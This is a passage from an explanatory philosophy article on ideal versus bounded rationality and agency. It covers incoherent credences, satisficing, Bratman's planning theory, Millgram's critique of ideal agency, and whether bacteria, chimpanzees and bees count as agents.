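|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 20p | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 10p | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0p | 0.320 | 0.720 |

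As the man moves down the table, he loses less money and becomes more accurate, whether or not it rains. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel claims more generally that less irrational credences are usually more accurate and better at guiding action. Jason Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her strategy needs a small change, but summarizes her result as showing that any incoherent credences can be nudged towards coherence in *some* way that is certain to make them more accurate and reduce the possible loss.

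Not every way of becoming more coherent has this effect. The man could also become perfectly coherent by giving rain a credence of 0.2 and no rain a credence of 0.8. If it rained, his inaccuracy would be 1.28, far worse than the 0.34 he started with. Coherence is also only one part of rationality, since a conspiracy theorist's credences might be perfectly coherent. Still, we can evidently use an unreachable standard to distinguish between people who fail to meet it. Nobody has coherent credences about everything, but the man has a good reason to prefer the credences in the second row of the table to those in the first, and he can easily adopt them.

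Carr defends ideal standards differently, by arguing that they apply to us even though we cannot meet them. She compares them to library rules. Kerry has a book due at six o'clock, and at 5:40 she is an hour away from the library. She ought to return the book by six. Given where she is, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second holds fixed her distance from the library. Similarly, a person ought never to forget any of her evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. According to Carr, ideal and ordinary standards rank beliefs in the same way and differ only in which human limitations they hold fixed.

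The norms-only version of the constraint faces a difficulty because anyone who limits standards to what humans can do must decide which human failings to hold fixed. People usually excuse forgetfulness and slow calculation, but they count unreliable rules of thumb and overoptimism as irrational, although these may be just as common. They also count somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else, as irrational, even though the patient cannot help it. Carr finds no principle behind these decisions and concludes that they depend on convention or context. She thinks only ideal standards can show what rationality fundamentally is, because they hold no such limitations fixed.

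Carr's evidence shows that the boundary is blurred, which is weaker than her conclusion that it is arbitrary. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but baldness is not a convention. Perhaps people criticize only the failings that a person can do something about. Carr considers a similar proposal and replies that memory and deductive skill also improve with practice, but this too shows only that the boundary is blurred. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) also disputes her view that ideal standards are more fundamental. It argues that robust norms require philosophers to check that findings about idealized believers hold in other contexts, and that non-ideal epistemology is needed to capture the nature of epistemic norms. Neither objection affects the library example. A standard can apply to someone who cannot meet it, and what that person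 ought to do given their limits is a separate question.

### When copying the ideal makes things worse

A person who knows what an ideal agent would do can still do worse by imitating it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. An ideal agent would waste time by checking the sum because it never makes mistakes, but people do and should sometimes check. Carr discusses an imaginary mathematician who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. An ideal agent could reason like that, but in a human it looks like a lucky guess.

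Philosophers call this the problem of second best, after a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, it may do better by departing from some of the others. For an individual, this means that correcting one fault can do harm while another remains.

Suppose a woman wants to make as much money as she can in the long run. She overconfidently thinks she has a 70% chance of winning certain bets when her real chance is 50%. She also fears losses too much, counting each pound lost as two. One of these bets would win her £150 or lose her £100, so on average she would gain £25. Another would win her £60 or lose her £100, so on average she would lose £20. To her, the first bet seems worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 200 = £45, and the second 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 200 = −£18. She takes the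 first and refuses the second, as an ideal agent with her aim would.

| Remaining faults | First bet seems worth | Second bet seems worth | What she takes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence and fear of loss | £45 | −£18 | The first bet | £25 |
| Fear of loss | −£25 | −£70 | Neither bet | £0 |
| Overconfidence | £75 | £12 | Both bets | £5 |
| None | £25 | −£20 | The first bet | £25 |

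Correcting only one fault would cost her money, because each offsets the other. She would do better to reduce both together. If she halved them, putting her chance of winning at 60% and counting each pound lost as £1.50, she would value the bets at £30 and −£24 and still choose correctly.

*Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) considers whether imperfect agents should learn from evidence in the same way as their ideal counterparts, and finds that this does not always give the best results. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, sets a person's new credence in a hypothesis equal to her old credence in it given the evidence. *Updating incoherent credences* (Staffel 2021) notes that this rule has no defined result for someone whose credences are already incoherent. It proposes that such a person should avoid any plan for revising her credences that would increase the guaranteed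 loss to which she could be exposed. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person either more or less coherent, depending on what she happens to observe. If so, how rational she ends up is partly a matter of luck.

The ideal is still relevant in these cases. In the betting example, it determines which choices are correct. But the woman cannot learn from it which of her faults to work on first. For that, she needs to know about her own psychology.

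Smith's theory of reasons faces the same problem. A woman loses a game of squash and is so angry that she wants to punch her opponent. Her fully rational counterpart would calmly go over and thank the opponent, but if the woman went over, she would throw a punch. Leffler compares two ways of treating the counterpart. Korsgaard treats it as an example to imitate, which gives the wrong result here. Smith treats it as an adviser who knows about the woman's temper and would tell her to walk away. In Leffler's version, the adviser tells her to do whatever will best satisfy the adviser's own weightier desires, given the woman's faults. This might mean leaving now and thanking her opponent later.

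The adviser has no human failings but must know exactly which ones the woman has. Advice that takes her failings into account may seem to excuse her too easily. Estlund would probably say that she can shake hands and that her temper, like Bill's selfishness, doesn't remove the requirement to do so. Leffler accepts that a person's imperfections can change what she has reason to do. The two views are compatible if "ought" works as it does in the library example. In that case, she ought to shake hands, but given that she would throw a punch, she ought to leave.

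### How far may an ideal agent differ from us?

Some philosophers, such as Elijah Millgram, reject ideal agency altogether. Leffler keeps it and allows an ideal agent that no human could match. This agent's beliefs, desires and ability to find means to its ends all work perfectly, and nothing in its situation interferes with them. But Leffler sets two limits on how the agent may differ from the person whose reasons it explains.

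Leffler calls the first limit CLOSE. An ideal agent's desires explain a person's reasons only if they cover circumstances similar enough to those the person may be in, including her species, planet and society. Cthulhu, the monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, might have perfectly rational desires, but they would not bear on what a human has reason to do. Leffler argues that idealizing an agent should make its mind work better and change nothing else. He also points out that people often know their reasons by knowing what they want, which would be hard to explain if the ideal agent's desires were very unlike theirs.

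The second limit, ROBUST, requires the ideal agent's dispositions and capacities to stay the same when circumstances change slightly. Leffler imagines an agent whose desire to drink when thirsty turns into a desire to wear a red jumper because the neighbours have got a cat. It would soon die of thirst, and it could not be ideal however well it reasoned at any one moment.

Leffler uses these limits to argue that an ideal agent cannot be too clever. Human circumstances include moderate scarcity, limited generosity, and other people who can overpower anyone who cheats them. In these circumstances, he argues, an ideal agent must want cooperation for its own sake, because others may punish a free rider so severely that it can no longer act rationally. One objection is that an ideal agent would be clever enough never to get caught. Leffler answers that rough equality of power is one of the circumstances,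 so anyone who made the ideal agent that clever would also have to make the people around it more capable.

This answer is less convincing than the limits themselves. A woman's ideal counterpart has to advise her on how to deal with her actual neighbours, and idealizing her doesn't make them any cleverer. CLOSE requires the counterpart's desires to cover a life among people like these neighbours, but it doesn't obviously require the counterpart to be no cleverer than they are.

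Leffler's limits resemble the constraint on theories of agency but are not a version of it. The known-capacity and possible-capacity versions of the constraint set a maximum on the powers a theory may require. CLOSE sets no maximum, since an agent with no false beliefs can satisfy it as long as its desires cover human circumstances. Even the limit on cleverness is relative, so a community of equally matched geniuses would meet it. And ROBUST may require *more* stability than people have, since the presence of other witnesses easily affects whether someone helps a stranger.

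CLOSE is nearer to Flanagan's phrase "creatures like us", because it connects an ideal to the kind of life the ideal is for. But it gives humans no special place. To explain an intelligent octopus's reasons, an ideal agent would need desires about life in the sea, and a perfectly rational human would be as useless to the octopus as Cthulhu is to us. Someone who rejects every limit on an ideal agent's powers could consistently accept CLOSE, since an adviser can know everything about a person's life without sharing any of her weaknesses.

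## What do theories built on human limits look like?

A woman deciding what to do about her temper or her rent has no flawless adviser and must make up her own mind with the time and memory she has. Some theorists start from her situation and ask how a *bounded agent*, one with limited time, memory, information or computing power, should think. Their theories easily satisfy a rule against demanding superhuman powers, because they assume human limits from the start. These theorists find it harder to explain why norms that come from our limits are norms of rationality and not just excuses.

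### Simon and the search for something good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon founded this approach in the 1950s. Economists usually assumed that people choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. Simon objected that people seldom know all their options, cannot foresee every consequence, and could not do the calculations even with that information. He called the rationality possible within these limits *bounded rationality*.

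One theory built on human limits describes *satisficing*, in which a person decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that standard. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat in a large city and scores each one she sees, with any score from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each viewing takes time and bus fare that she values at one point of quality. If she takes the first flat that scores at least *t*, its score will average (100 + *t*)/2, and she will need 100/(100 − *t*) viewings on average.

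| Lowest score she accepts | Average score of her flat | Average number of viewings | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

Her best standard is about 86. Insisting on 99 would get her a slightly better flat and use up everything she gained from it.

In this example she is still maximizing, with the time and effort of the search now included. But to work out that 86 is best, she has to know how the scores are distributed and how to weigh the time and effort of another viewing against the chance of a higher score. Finding that out would take time too, and she would then have to decide how much time to spend on it. Simon avoided this regress by supposing that people adjust their standards as they go, raising them when good options turn up quickly and lowering them when they do not.

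Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, distinguishes two ways of understanding such shortcuts. On the older view, there is a correct procedure, such as maximizing expected utility, and satisficing is an easier substitute that usually gives good enough answers. More recent work drops the assumption that a correct procedure always exists. Hardly anyone's preferences are orderly enough to give them a utility function, so advice to maximize expected utility may not pick out any option for someone like the woman who cannot rank surgery against the violin. Millgram adds that every shortcut suits some environments and not others. If the flat-hunter moves to a city where nothing scores above 75 and keeps her old standard, she will never stop looking.

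### Why bounded agents make plans

Michael Bratman's planning theory applies this kind of reasoning to intentions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) asks why we form intentions for the future and don't "just cross our bridges when we come to them". He answers that we are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and if we left every decision until the moment of action, we would often have to act before we had finished thinking. We also need to coordinate our actions with other people's and with our own future actions.

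His example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday:

1. He decides to fly on Sunday and leaves open how he will get to the airport. His plan is partial, because he cannot work out every detail in advance.
2. The plan gives him a problem to solve, so he now considers ways of reaching the airport.
3. His other plans rule out some solutions. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon.
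4. He compares the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting, by weighing speed and convenience against cost.
5. When the time comes, he acts on his plan without going over it again, unless something has given him cause to.

Bratman derives norms for plans from what they must be like to do this work. They must be *consistent* with one another and with his beliefs. If he planned to be with his friend and in the limousine at the same time, he could not carry out both plans, and his wife would not know when to meet him. Plans must also have *means-end coherence*, so he has to fill in the necessary steps in time. And they must be *stable*, since a plan he kept reconsidering would save him no thought. Wishes don't have to meet these norms. As Bratman told Stanford News (2018), a person can wish to be a millionaire and also wish not to spend much time earning money.

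Stability is the most controversial of these norms. Davidson thought an intention is like an interim report on what seems desirable, and there is generally no reason to act on it if one's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Suppose a woman is on her way to the theatre when she learns of a string quartet concert. Let *b* be what she would gain by switching and *c* the trouble of reconsidering, including rearranging dinner and telling her friends. Reconsidering is worth it only if *b* > *c*. If *b* is smaller, it can be reasonable for her to go to the theatre even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had been deciding for the first time that evening.

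She cannot compare *b* with *c* every time, because comparing them is itself deliberation. Bratman says people rely on habits about when to reconsider, which are reasonable if their long-term effect on the satisfaction of a person's rational desires is above some appropriate threshold. If her habits meet this threshold, she was reasonable not to reconsider on this occasion. The test resembles Simon's because the habits only have to be good enough, not the best possible.

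An argument from human limits also needs an accurate picture of how humans plan, and some researchers doubt Bratman's. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) draws on reinforcement learning, an approach in cognitive science that models agents as making choices and learning from the outcomes. It criticizes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that people then switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The two kinds of thinking do sometimes mix. For example, a man comparing flights to Lima may realize how much he dislikes long journeys and drop the trip. Bratman could treat this as reconsidering for good cause, so one such case does little to weaken his account. It would be a bigger problem for him if people regularly revised their ends while planning, even when they had learned nothing unwelcome.

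### Would an unlimited agent need plans?

If thinking took no time or effort, an agent could work out every detail of a trip at once, or leave it all to the last second. It could also reconsider without effort, so unless a change would inconvenience other people, it would have no reason to stick to a plan it could improve. Partial plans and much of their stability therefore depend on limited powers of thought.

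Coordination would still matter. However fast a traveller thinks, she cannot board a full plane, so she has to buy her ticket early. She might not need an intention for this, since she could predict that flying will still seem best to her on Sunday. But she cannot predict her choice this way when two options are equally good. Two motorways, the 101 and the 280, lead up the peninsula to San Francisco. If a friend is going to meet her beside one of them, she has to settle on a road, and her preferences don't determine which. She also has to stay with her choice, because she can change her mind faster than her friend can get to the other road.

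So an unlimited agent living among others would probably need consistent intentions. Bratman's argument for the rest of the planning theory applies only to agents with limits like ours. This suits his purpose, since *Planning Theory of Acting Together* states that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents. Proponents of the argument from clear cases therefore cannot refute him by finding a person who never plans.

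### The charge of plan-worship

J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would follow a generally useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. Bratman faces a similar complaint. Suppose the woman on her way to the theatre stops to think and sees that the quartet would be better even after the rearranging. If she goes to the theatre anyway, she seems merely stubborn. In 1992 Bratman restricted his argument to cases in which people do not stop to deliberate about reconsidering, which avoids the complaint but leaves the norms without support in other cases.

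Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that practical benefits do not fully explain why the norms apply on each occasion. He adds that the norms also reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself. A woman who plans to leave her job in June and also plans to lead a project there in July has not settled where she stands, so she can hardly be governing herself on that matter.

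This makes the norms depend on how much people care about governing themselves. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, suspects that they care less than Bratman supposes. He points out that readers of romances and thrillers long to be swept away by passion or events, and that people have children, take jobs with capricious employers, and use their phones to rearrange lunch at the last minute. Little of this is good evidence. Just as people who value money still spend it, someone who values self-government can give up some of it to have a child.

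Millgram's example of a battalion commander is more troublesome. The commander carries out other people's orders, yet if his plans are inconsistent, he goes wrong in the same way as a person running her own life. One explanation should cover both cases, and Bratman's original argument covers them better than his later one, because both people have limited time and many things to coordinate.

### Grice's imaginary creatures

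Bratman also supports the planning theory with a method that Paul Grice, a British philosopher, proposed in the 1970s. Grice imagined designing a series of creatures, which he called "pirots", each with more psychological powers than the one before. *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)* quotes him as saying that they are "to serve as a model (or models) for actual creatures". After each stage, the designer compares the result with the psychological concepts we apply to real creatures, and revises the design if it falls short. *Before meaning*, a chapter that retraces the thought experiment, starts with simple organisms and adds processes that help them represent their surroundings and survive.

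The method is meant to show what a psychological concept is for. A creature that only reacts to what touches it has no use for memory, but one that must return to a water hole does. In "Valuing and the Will", Bratman starts with creatures that act on whichever desire is strongest, then gives them plans, and eventually policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Each addition solves a problem the simpler creatures had.

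The constraint on theories of agency still applies to pirots, even though they are not human. Grice wanted models of actual creatures, so human limits become relevant when the designer compares a pirot with us. A pirot with perfect memory would be a poor model of us, however well it worked.

The comparison requires evidence that people have a capacity, not just that it would be useful to them, because people can lack useful capacities, such as the ability to see behind them. Many people plainly make plans, but it is less obvious that they have lasting policies about how much weight to give their desires. Gary Watson, a prominent theorist of agency, conceded that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have coherent life-plans.

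Different designs can also produce the same behaviour. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* imagines a customer called Dee who wants creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets together. The Bratman firm offers to build them using nothing fundamentally different from what goes into individual planning agents, while the Gilbert firm offers its own design. If both firms succeeded, watching the creatures carry the table would not tell Dee which design human beings have.

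Creature construction can show that a set of powers would be enough for a kind of agency, but not that the powers are necessary or that people have them. If it is used only to show that powers are sufficient, it is consistent with the constraint, which applies only to necessary conditions.

### Morton on minds and environments

In *Toward an Ecological Theory of the Norms of Practical Deliberation* (2011), Jennifer Morton argues more generally that the norms of good deliberation depend on how an agent's psychological capacities interact with its environment. Bratman cites her article alongside Grice's lecture and his own essay. On Morton's view, agents with different minds may have different norms, and so may similar agents in different environments. Many constitutivists would reject this because they think norms come from the nature of agency, which would make them the same for every agent.

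A farmer does well to decide in winter what she will sow in spring and to stick to it. A casual labourer learns each morning whether there is work that day, so if she fixed her whole week on Sunday, she would be breaking arrangements by Tuesday. She can be as intelligent and strong-willed as the farmer and still do better by deciding less in advance. In a later paper, *Reasoning under Scarcity*, Morton uses psychological research on the effects of having too little to argue that an agent's context helps determine which norms should structure her deliberation. Concentrating on this week's bills may then be sensible rather than a failure of foresight.

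Morton's view is close to the norms-only version of the constraint, but it gives the human species no special place. It also raises the question of how finely to divide environments. If each person had her own norms for each afternoon, it would be hard to say that anyone ever deliberated badly. Morton can avoid this problem by assessing ways of deliberating over the range of situations an agent usually meets, as Bratman does with habits. The labourer would then reason badly if she forgot her rent every month, even if forgetting it in March happened to do her no harm.

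### Millgram's case against ideal agency

Millgram goes further than Morton. He holds that all real agency is bounded and that philosophers should not try to describe an ideal form of it. By agency he means mainly *determination*, the capacity to stay on course. A gust of wind or a group of children may stop a ball he kicks across a car park towards his car, but if he walks there himself, he leans into the wind and goes round the children. Agents also have to withstand good reasons to change course. For example, a friend of his has rightly decided to keep one day a week free, but there is a good argument for giving up that day to do any of the tasks on her list.

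A trait that helps an agent pursue its aims in one environment can hinder it in another. An incorruptible official does well in an honest institution but gets nothing done in one where colleagues work only in return for favours. Millgram says the same is true of whole designs for agency.

| What guides the agent | Where it works | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Desires or goals | Where the goals still make sense | After a revolution, for a social climber who cared only about his standing among the nobility |
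| Plans and policies | In a stable society, for people with some money to spare | In a failed state, or where any small expense upsets the plan |
| Feedback, by doing more of whatever goes well | Where old goals have lapsed and the agent needs new ones | Around addictive drugs, which act directly on the feeling that things are going well |

Millgram argues that an ideal agent would have to stay on course everywhere, and so would have to change its own design as it moved from place to place. He compares it to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in with any company. Such a man might conform out of fear in a hostile society, but in a newly founded kibbutz he would have to conform out of enthusiasm for its ideals. His reason for caring about his mission would then have changed, so it is unclear why it should count as the same mission. Millgram concludes that we do not understand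 what an endlessly adaptable agent would be, and therefore cannot use it to explain ordinary agents.

Millgram has a good argument against an ideal of staying on course in *every* environment, but few defenders of ideal agents need an ideal that extreme. Leffler's ideal agent only has to suit circumstances like those of the person whose reasons it explains, and Millgram's argument gives no reason to think such an agent is incoherent.

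### The professor who has to abandon his policies

Millgram's main criticism of Bratman concerns policies. Bratman thinks a desire is fully a person's own when her policies about what to count as a reason support acting on it. He thinks these policies represent where she stands because they hold her life together. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) replies that policies could hold her life together without representing where she stands, just as covers hold a book together without expressing its content. He also thinks that policies fail people when they most need to think for themselves.

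He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor has policies of taking his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours when making important choices, and keeping politics out of his career decisions. Then the professor loses the right to hold an academic post and hears rumours about what is happening to people who have been arrested. His supervisor tells him things are bound to improve. The professor ought to drop his policies and leave the country, but none of them requires it. On Bratman's account, it is hard to see how the decision to flee could be fully his own, although it may be the most independent decision of his life.

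Philosophers tend to reply by proposing a policy that would have covered the case, such as stopping to think in an emergency. Millgram answers that a person cannot recognize every kind of emergency in advance. He also finds a logical error in the reply. Even if every situation could be handled by some policy, it does not follow that a single policy could handle them all, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not mean that everyone has the same mother.

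Bratman might say that the professor surely has a policy of treating his own survival as a weighty reason, and that this policy supports his escape. This is plausible and makes the example less clear than Millgram suggests. But the professor can apply that policy only once he believes his life is in danger, and his policy about rumours hinders that belief. He has to judge that this is the time to listen to rumours, and he can't derive that judgement from a policy of valuing survival.

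The case shows that Bratman's theory leaves out something important, and Bratman himself has called the article a "deep challenge". The case does not refute him, because he never claimed that policies are the *only* route to self-government. Millgram proposes that human beings are "serial hyperspecializers", who adapt closely to one niche, such as a profession, and later have to leave it for another. Plans and policies work well within a niche, but moving between niches takes some other ability, which he does not describe in detail. A theory built on human limits can thus be too narrow even when it demands nothing superhuman, because it may describe only one of the ways people cope.

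### Do these theories turn defects into norms?

People forget things, tire easily and panic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that nobody disputes that people have these limits, but philosophers disagree about how far the limits should shape their theories. If the norms of rationality depend on what limited minds can do, every additional weakness seems to lower the standard, and a lazy person could claim laziness as a limit.

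The objection partly confuses taking account of a limit with approving of it. Engineers who set a speed limit consider how slowly drivers react without recommending slow reactions. Millgram makes a similar point about the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought the rules of reasoning depend on how minds work. Mill compared those rules to the laws of a state, which tell people what to do rather than report what they usually do.

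Simon can reply that a satisficer's standard depends on how much time and effort each further search requires, not on how hard people actually search. If the flat-hunter accepted anything above 30 out of laziness, she would end up, on average, about 22 points worse off than with her best standard. Bratman can point out that people often break his norms. A man who intends to catch a plane but never books a seat is irrational by the planning theory, however common that failing is. An unlimited agent would also need consistent intentions, so the consistency norm, at least, is not a concession to human weakness.

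The objection is harder for Morton, because her norms vary with the agent's psychology. If a man cannot resist a drink once he is in a bar, her norms might seem to permit him to drink. She can answer that they tell him how to pursue his aims given that weakness, for instance by walking home along a route that avoids the bar. A stronger-willed man would not need that precaution, so a weakness can make the norms stricter. She can also say that a way of thinking is right for someone in poverty without suggesting that anyone should have to live in poverty.

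Millgram would reject the word "defect" because it implies an ideal that the agent falls short of. He can still say that an agent has failed when it drifts off course in an environment that suits it, because this judgment requires only a comparison. Comparisons do not need an ideal, just as we can tell that one bridge is stronger than another without any idea of a perfectly strong bridge.

*Human bounds* (2010) argues that a theory of bounded rationality should describe desirable situations that limited agents can hope to achieve, rather than lay down rules defining good responses to a person's limitations. This removes the lazy man's excuse, because no rule refers to his laziness, but it also gives him less help in deciding what to do next.

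All these theories still need a way to choose which limits to hold fixed, a choice that Carr thought no principle could settle. A reasonable way is to hold fixed whatever the agent cannot change before she has to act. A doctor with one minute to choose a treatment has to work with the memory she has. If she has a year before she next faces the same choice, she can plan around her poor memory, and she would be at fault if she did nothing about it.

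## Does the constraint exclude animals, groups or AI systems?

Most theories of bounded agency start from human limits. Chimpanzees, companies and computer programs have different limits, so a rule that ties theories of agency to human capacities might seem to exclude them. Whether it does depends on which of two claims the rule expresses, and philosophers easily confuse the two.

### A ceiling and a template

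A rule sets a *ceiling* if it says that agency may not require more than humans can do. It uses humans as a *template* if it says that agency requires what humans typically do, such as speaking, planning and reflecting on their motives. A school would set a ceiling if it limited its entrance exam to questions its own teachers can answer, and the exam could still be easy enough for a five-year-old. It would be using its teachers as a template if it admitted only children who already knew everything the teachers know, and very few children would qualify.

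Let H be the set of capacities humans have, K the set of capacities typical of humans, and N the set of capacities a theory requires for agency.

- Ceiling: N ⊆ H (whatever agency requires, humans have).
- Template: K ⊆ N (whatever is typical of humans, agency requires).

The known-capacity and possible-capacity versions of the constraint are both ceilings, which means that every capacity in N, the set a theory requires for agency, must also be in H. They differ only in whether H contains the capacities we know humans have or those humans could have. Removing a requirement from N never violates a ceiling and can only widen the range of beings that count as agents, so neither version can exclude an agent for being too simple. A template can only narrow that range, because it adds requirements.

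Humans are the agents we are surest of, but this shows only that agency can't require anything humans lack. Philosophers tend to go further and treat humans as the template for agency. They study what happens when a person acts intentionally, find beliefs, desires and intentions, and conclude that agency consists in these. Gold was a clear example of a metal long before chemists knew what metals have in common, but anyone who inferred from it that metals must be yellow and never rust would have wrongly excluded iron.

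Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary agency. It is hard, for example, to say what a bacterium has that a falling leaf lacks. Pacherie considers simpler behaviour separately and looks for the minimal conditions under which it counts as agency. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, makes a related complaint about philosophers who count cats and dogs as agents. He says they are in effect stretching an account they developed by thinking about people.

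*Why people are atypical agents* proposes reversing the method. The prototypes of agency would be insects and other simple systems that pursue goals and respond to feedback, and people would be agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are. This replaces one template with another, and it treats the agents we are most certain about as derivative cases. The claim in the title is still defensible, because people can be clear examples of agents without being typical ones.

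John Hyman's theory avoids templates more simply. According to *On Action and Integration*, Hyman holds that to act, in general, is to cause a change, and that anything that acts is a substance, a persisting thing such as a person or a stone. His condition about integrated systems applies only to *human* action, so other agents need not meet it. The drawback is that, on this view, acid acts when it dissolves a coin, and most people who ask whether bacteria are agents want to know whether bacteria do anything more than that.

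### Single-celled organisms

Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, defends a notion of agency that covers the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that has no brain and makes no plans. As Pollon explains, Burge starts from examples that seem active, such as swimming, eating and mating. To eat, a paramecium turns its whole body until the side with its gullet faces the food, whereas only part of it is involved when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge proposes that an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". Coughing and shivering are useful, and we attribute them to the whole animal, but this definition is supposed to exclude them because peripheral systems produce them.

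Pollon objects that Burge's account leaves unclear what the central capacities of a creature without a brain could be. For larger animals, Burge points to the central nervous system. The nearest equivalent in a single cell is the nucleus, but it regulates virtually everything the cell does. If control by the nucleus were enough, all the cell's behaviour would be action, and Burge could no longer distinguish action from other behaviour. A defender could say that Burge offered only examples and a rough characterization, which biologists will one day make precise. Pollon replies that the account would then be trivial, because it would be compatible with anything biologists might discover.

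That objection is strong against Burge's criterion but weaker against his examples. Turning towards food does seem different from absorbing a protein, even if nobody has yet said exactly how. Pollon suggests that simple organisms move towards the best overall place for them, given several features of their surroundings that often compete. A water flea, for instance, might have to balance food against danger. A biologist could test this by changing one feature and watching whether the animals settle on a different compromise.

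Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for agency, none of which mentions beliefs or intentions:

- *Individuality*: the system itself marks the boundary between it and its environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If all unity came from observers, each observer would need another observer to make *it* a unit, and so on without end.
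- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so that it can do better or worse by them.

They combine the conditions by defining agency as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. Protocells, chemical systems simpler than any living cell, can meet this definition. The definition does not restrict agency to living things, but robots have trouble meeting it. People often call a robot an agent only because its parts are bolted together and it does what its designer wanted, in which case its unity and norms come from somebody else. A theory that is not modeled on humans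 can therefore still be hard for a sophisticated machine to satisfy.

Fermín Fulda argues that bacteria are agents even though they do not think. He thinks they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that thinkers have. On his account, agency is the capacity to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities for action that an environment offers a creature. He argues that people feel forced to treat bacteria either as automata or as full-blown thinkers because they assume that agency requires cognition. Defenders of the enactive approach, which explains minds by the way organisms maintain themselves, go further and hold that every organism has basic agency, according to a review of *Evolving Enactivism*.

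Explaining how a capacity evolved doesn't show that it isn't agency, since evolution also produced human brains. A biologist may object that calling bacteria agents adds nothing, because natural selection already explains why they swim towards food. This objection has more force against anyone who treats "it is an agent" as the explanation of the swimming, since the word only renames what needed explaining.

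### Chimpanzees, cats and bees

The dispute about chimpanzees concerns acting for reasons. Arruda and Povinelli imagine a chimpanzee called Megan who uses a stick to pull a banana towards her. They distinguish *reason-considered* action, in which an agent takes a reason as her own and thinks about it as a reason, from *reason-directed* action, in which a consideration guides what she does without her representing it as a reason. The man who chose a hooked cane to reach his flour performed a reason-considered action. They argue that Megan, like the driver who found herself at home, performs a reason-directed one, even if she cannot do anything more reflective.

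Arruda and Povinelli deny that Megan is a deficient human agent. They regard her kind of agency as a set of capacities that evolved to solve the problems chimpanzees face, and the human kind as a recent and highly unusual elaboration of something widespread in nature. They also say they are not weakening the requirements for agency, only finding a conception that suits chimpanzees. This is hard to accept, because they still require agents to act for reasons but no longer require them to grasp those reasons as their own. However, there is nothing wrong with weakening requirements that were too strict, and a constraint that only sets an upper limit on those requirements allows it.

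Susan Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that a reason can be an animal's own if the animal's perceptions and intentions combine flexibly to make an action appropriate from its perspective. This answers the possible objection that a reason Megan has never conceptualized may explain her behaviour but cannot be *her* reason. Such flexibility requires that the animal can try another means to the same end when one fails. If Megan's stick is too short and she looks for a longer one, the goal of getting the banana explains both efforts, whereas a reflex triggered by the sight of a banana would not explain the search.

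Beauchamp and Wobber (2014), in *Autonomy in chimpanzees*, make a bolder claim, since many philosophers think autonomy requires more than agency. They hold that a creature acts autonomously if it initiates its own intentional action and is free of controlling influences, and that chimpanzees can meet both conditions although their psychological mechanisms differ from ours. On this view, whether Megan qualifies would depend on what her mechanisms enable her to do, whereas a theory modelled on how human minds work would exclude her whatever her abilities.

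A theory can exclude simple animals without using humans as its template. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, supposes that a bee which senses nectar keeps trying to fly towards it despite plentiful evidence of an impassable barrier. She doubts that such a bee is an intentional agent, because a category containing both it and an adult human would be so varied that philosophers could say little of interest about all its members. She therefore considers further conditions: flexible behaviour, rational revision of information, desires or something like them, and some independence from the desires that biology or a designer has supplied.

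O'Brien next considers a cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, and retreats to lie in the sun until the dog has gone. She compares it with a hungry child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks it would be wrong to take it, and decides not to. The child can recognize reasons as reasons and choose between options, while O'Brien supposes that the cat can do neither. She could exclude the cat by requiring these powers for intentional agency, but she prefers to use them to distinguish kinds of intentional agent.

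O'Brien excludes the bee on the grounds that a narrower category would be more useful. That is a respectable reason, and it doesn't depend on any resemblance to humans. But it only supports excluding the bee from *intentional* agency, and the bee could still be an agent of another kind. Biologists would have to determine whether real bees are as rigid as the imaginary one.

### Groups

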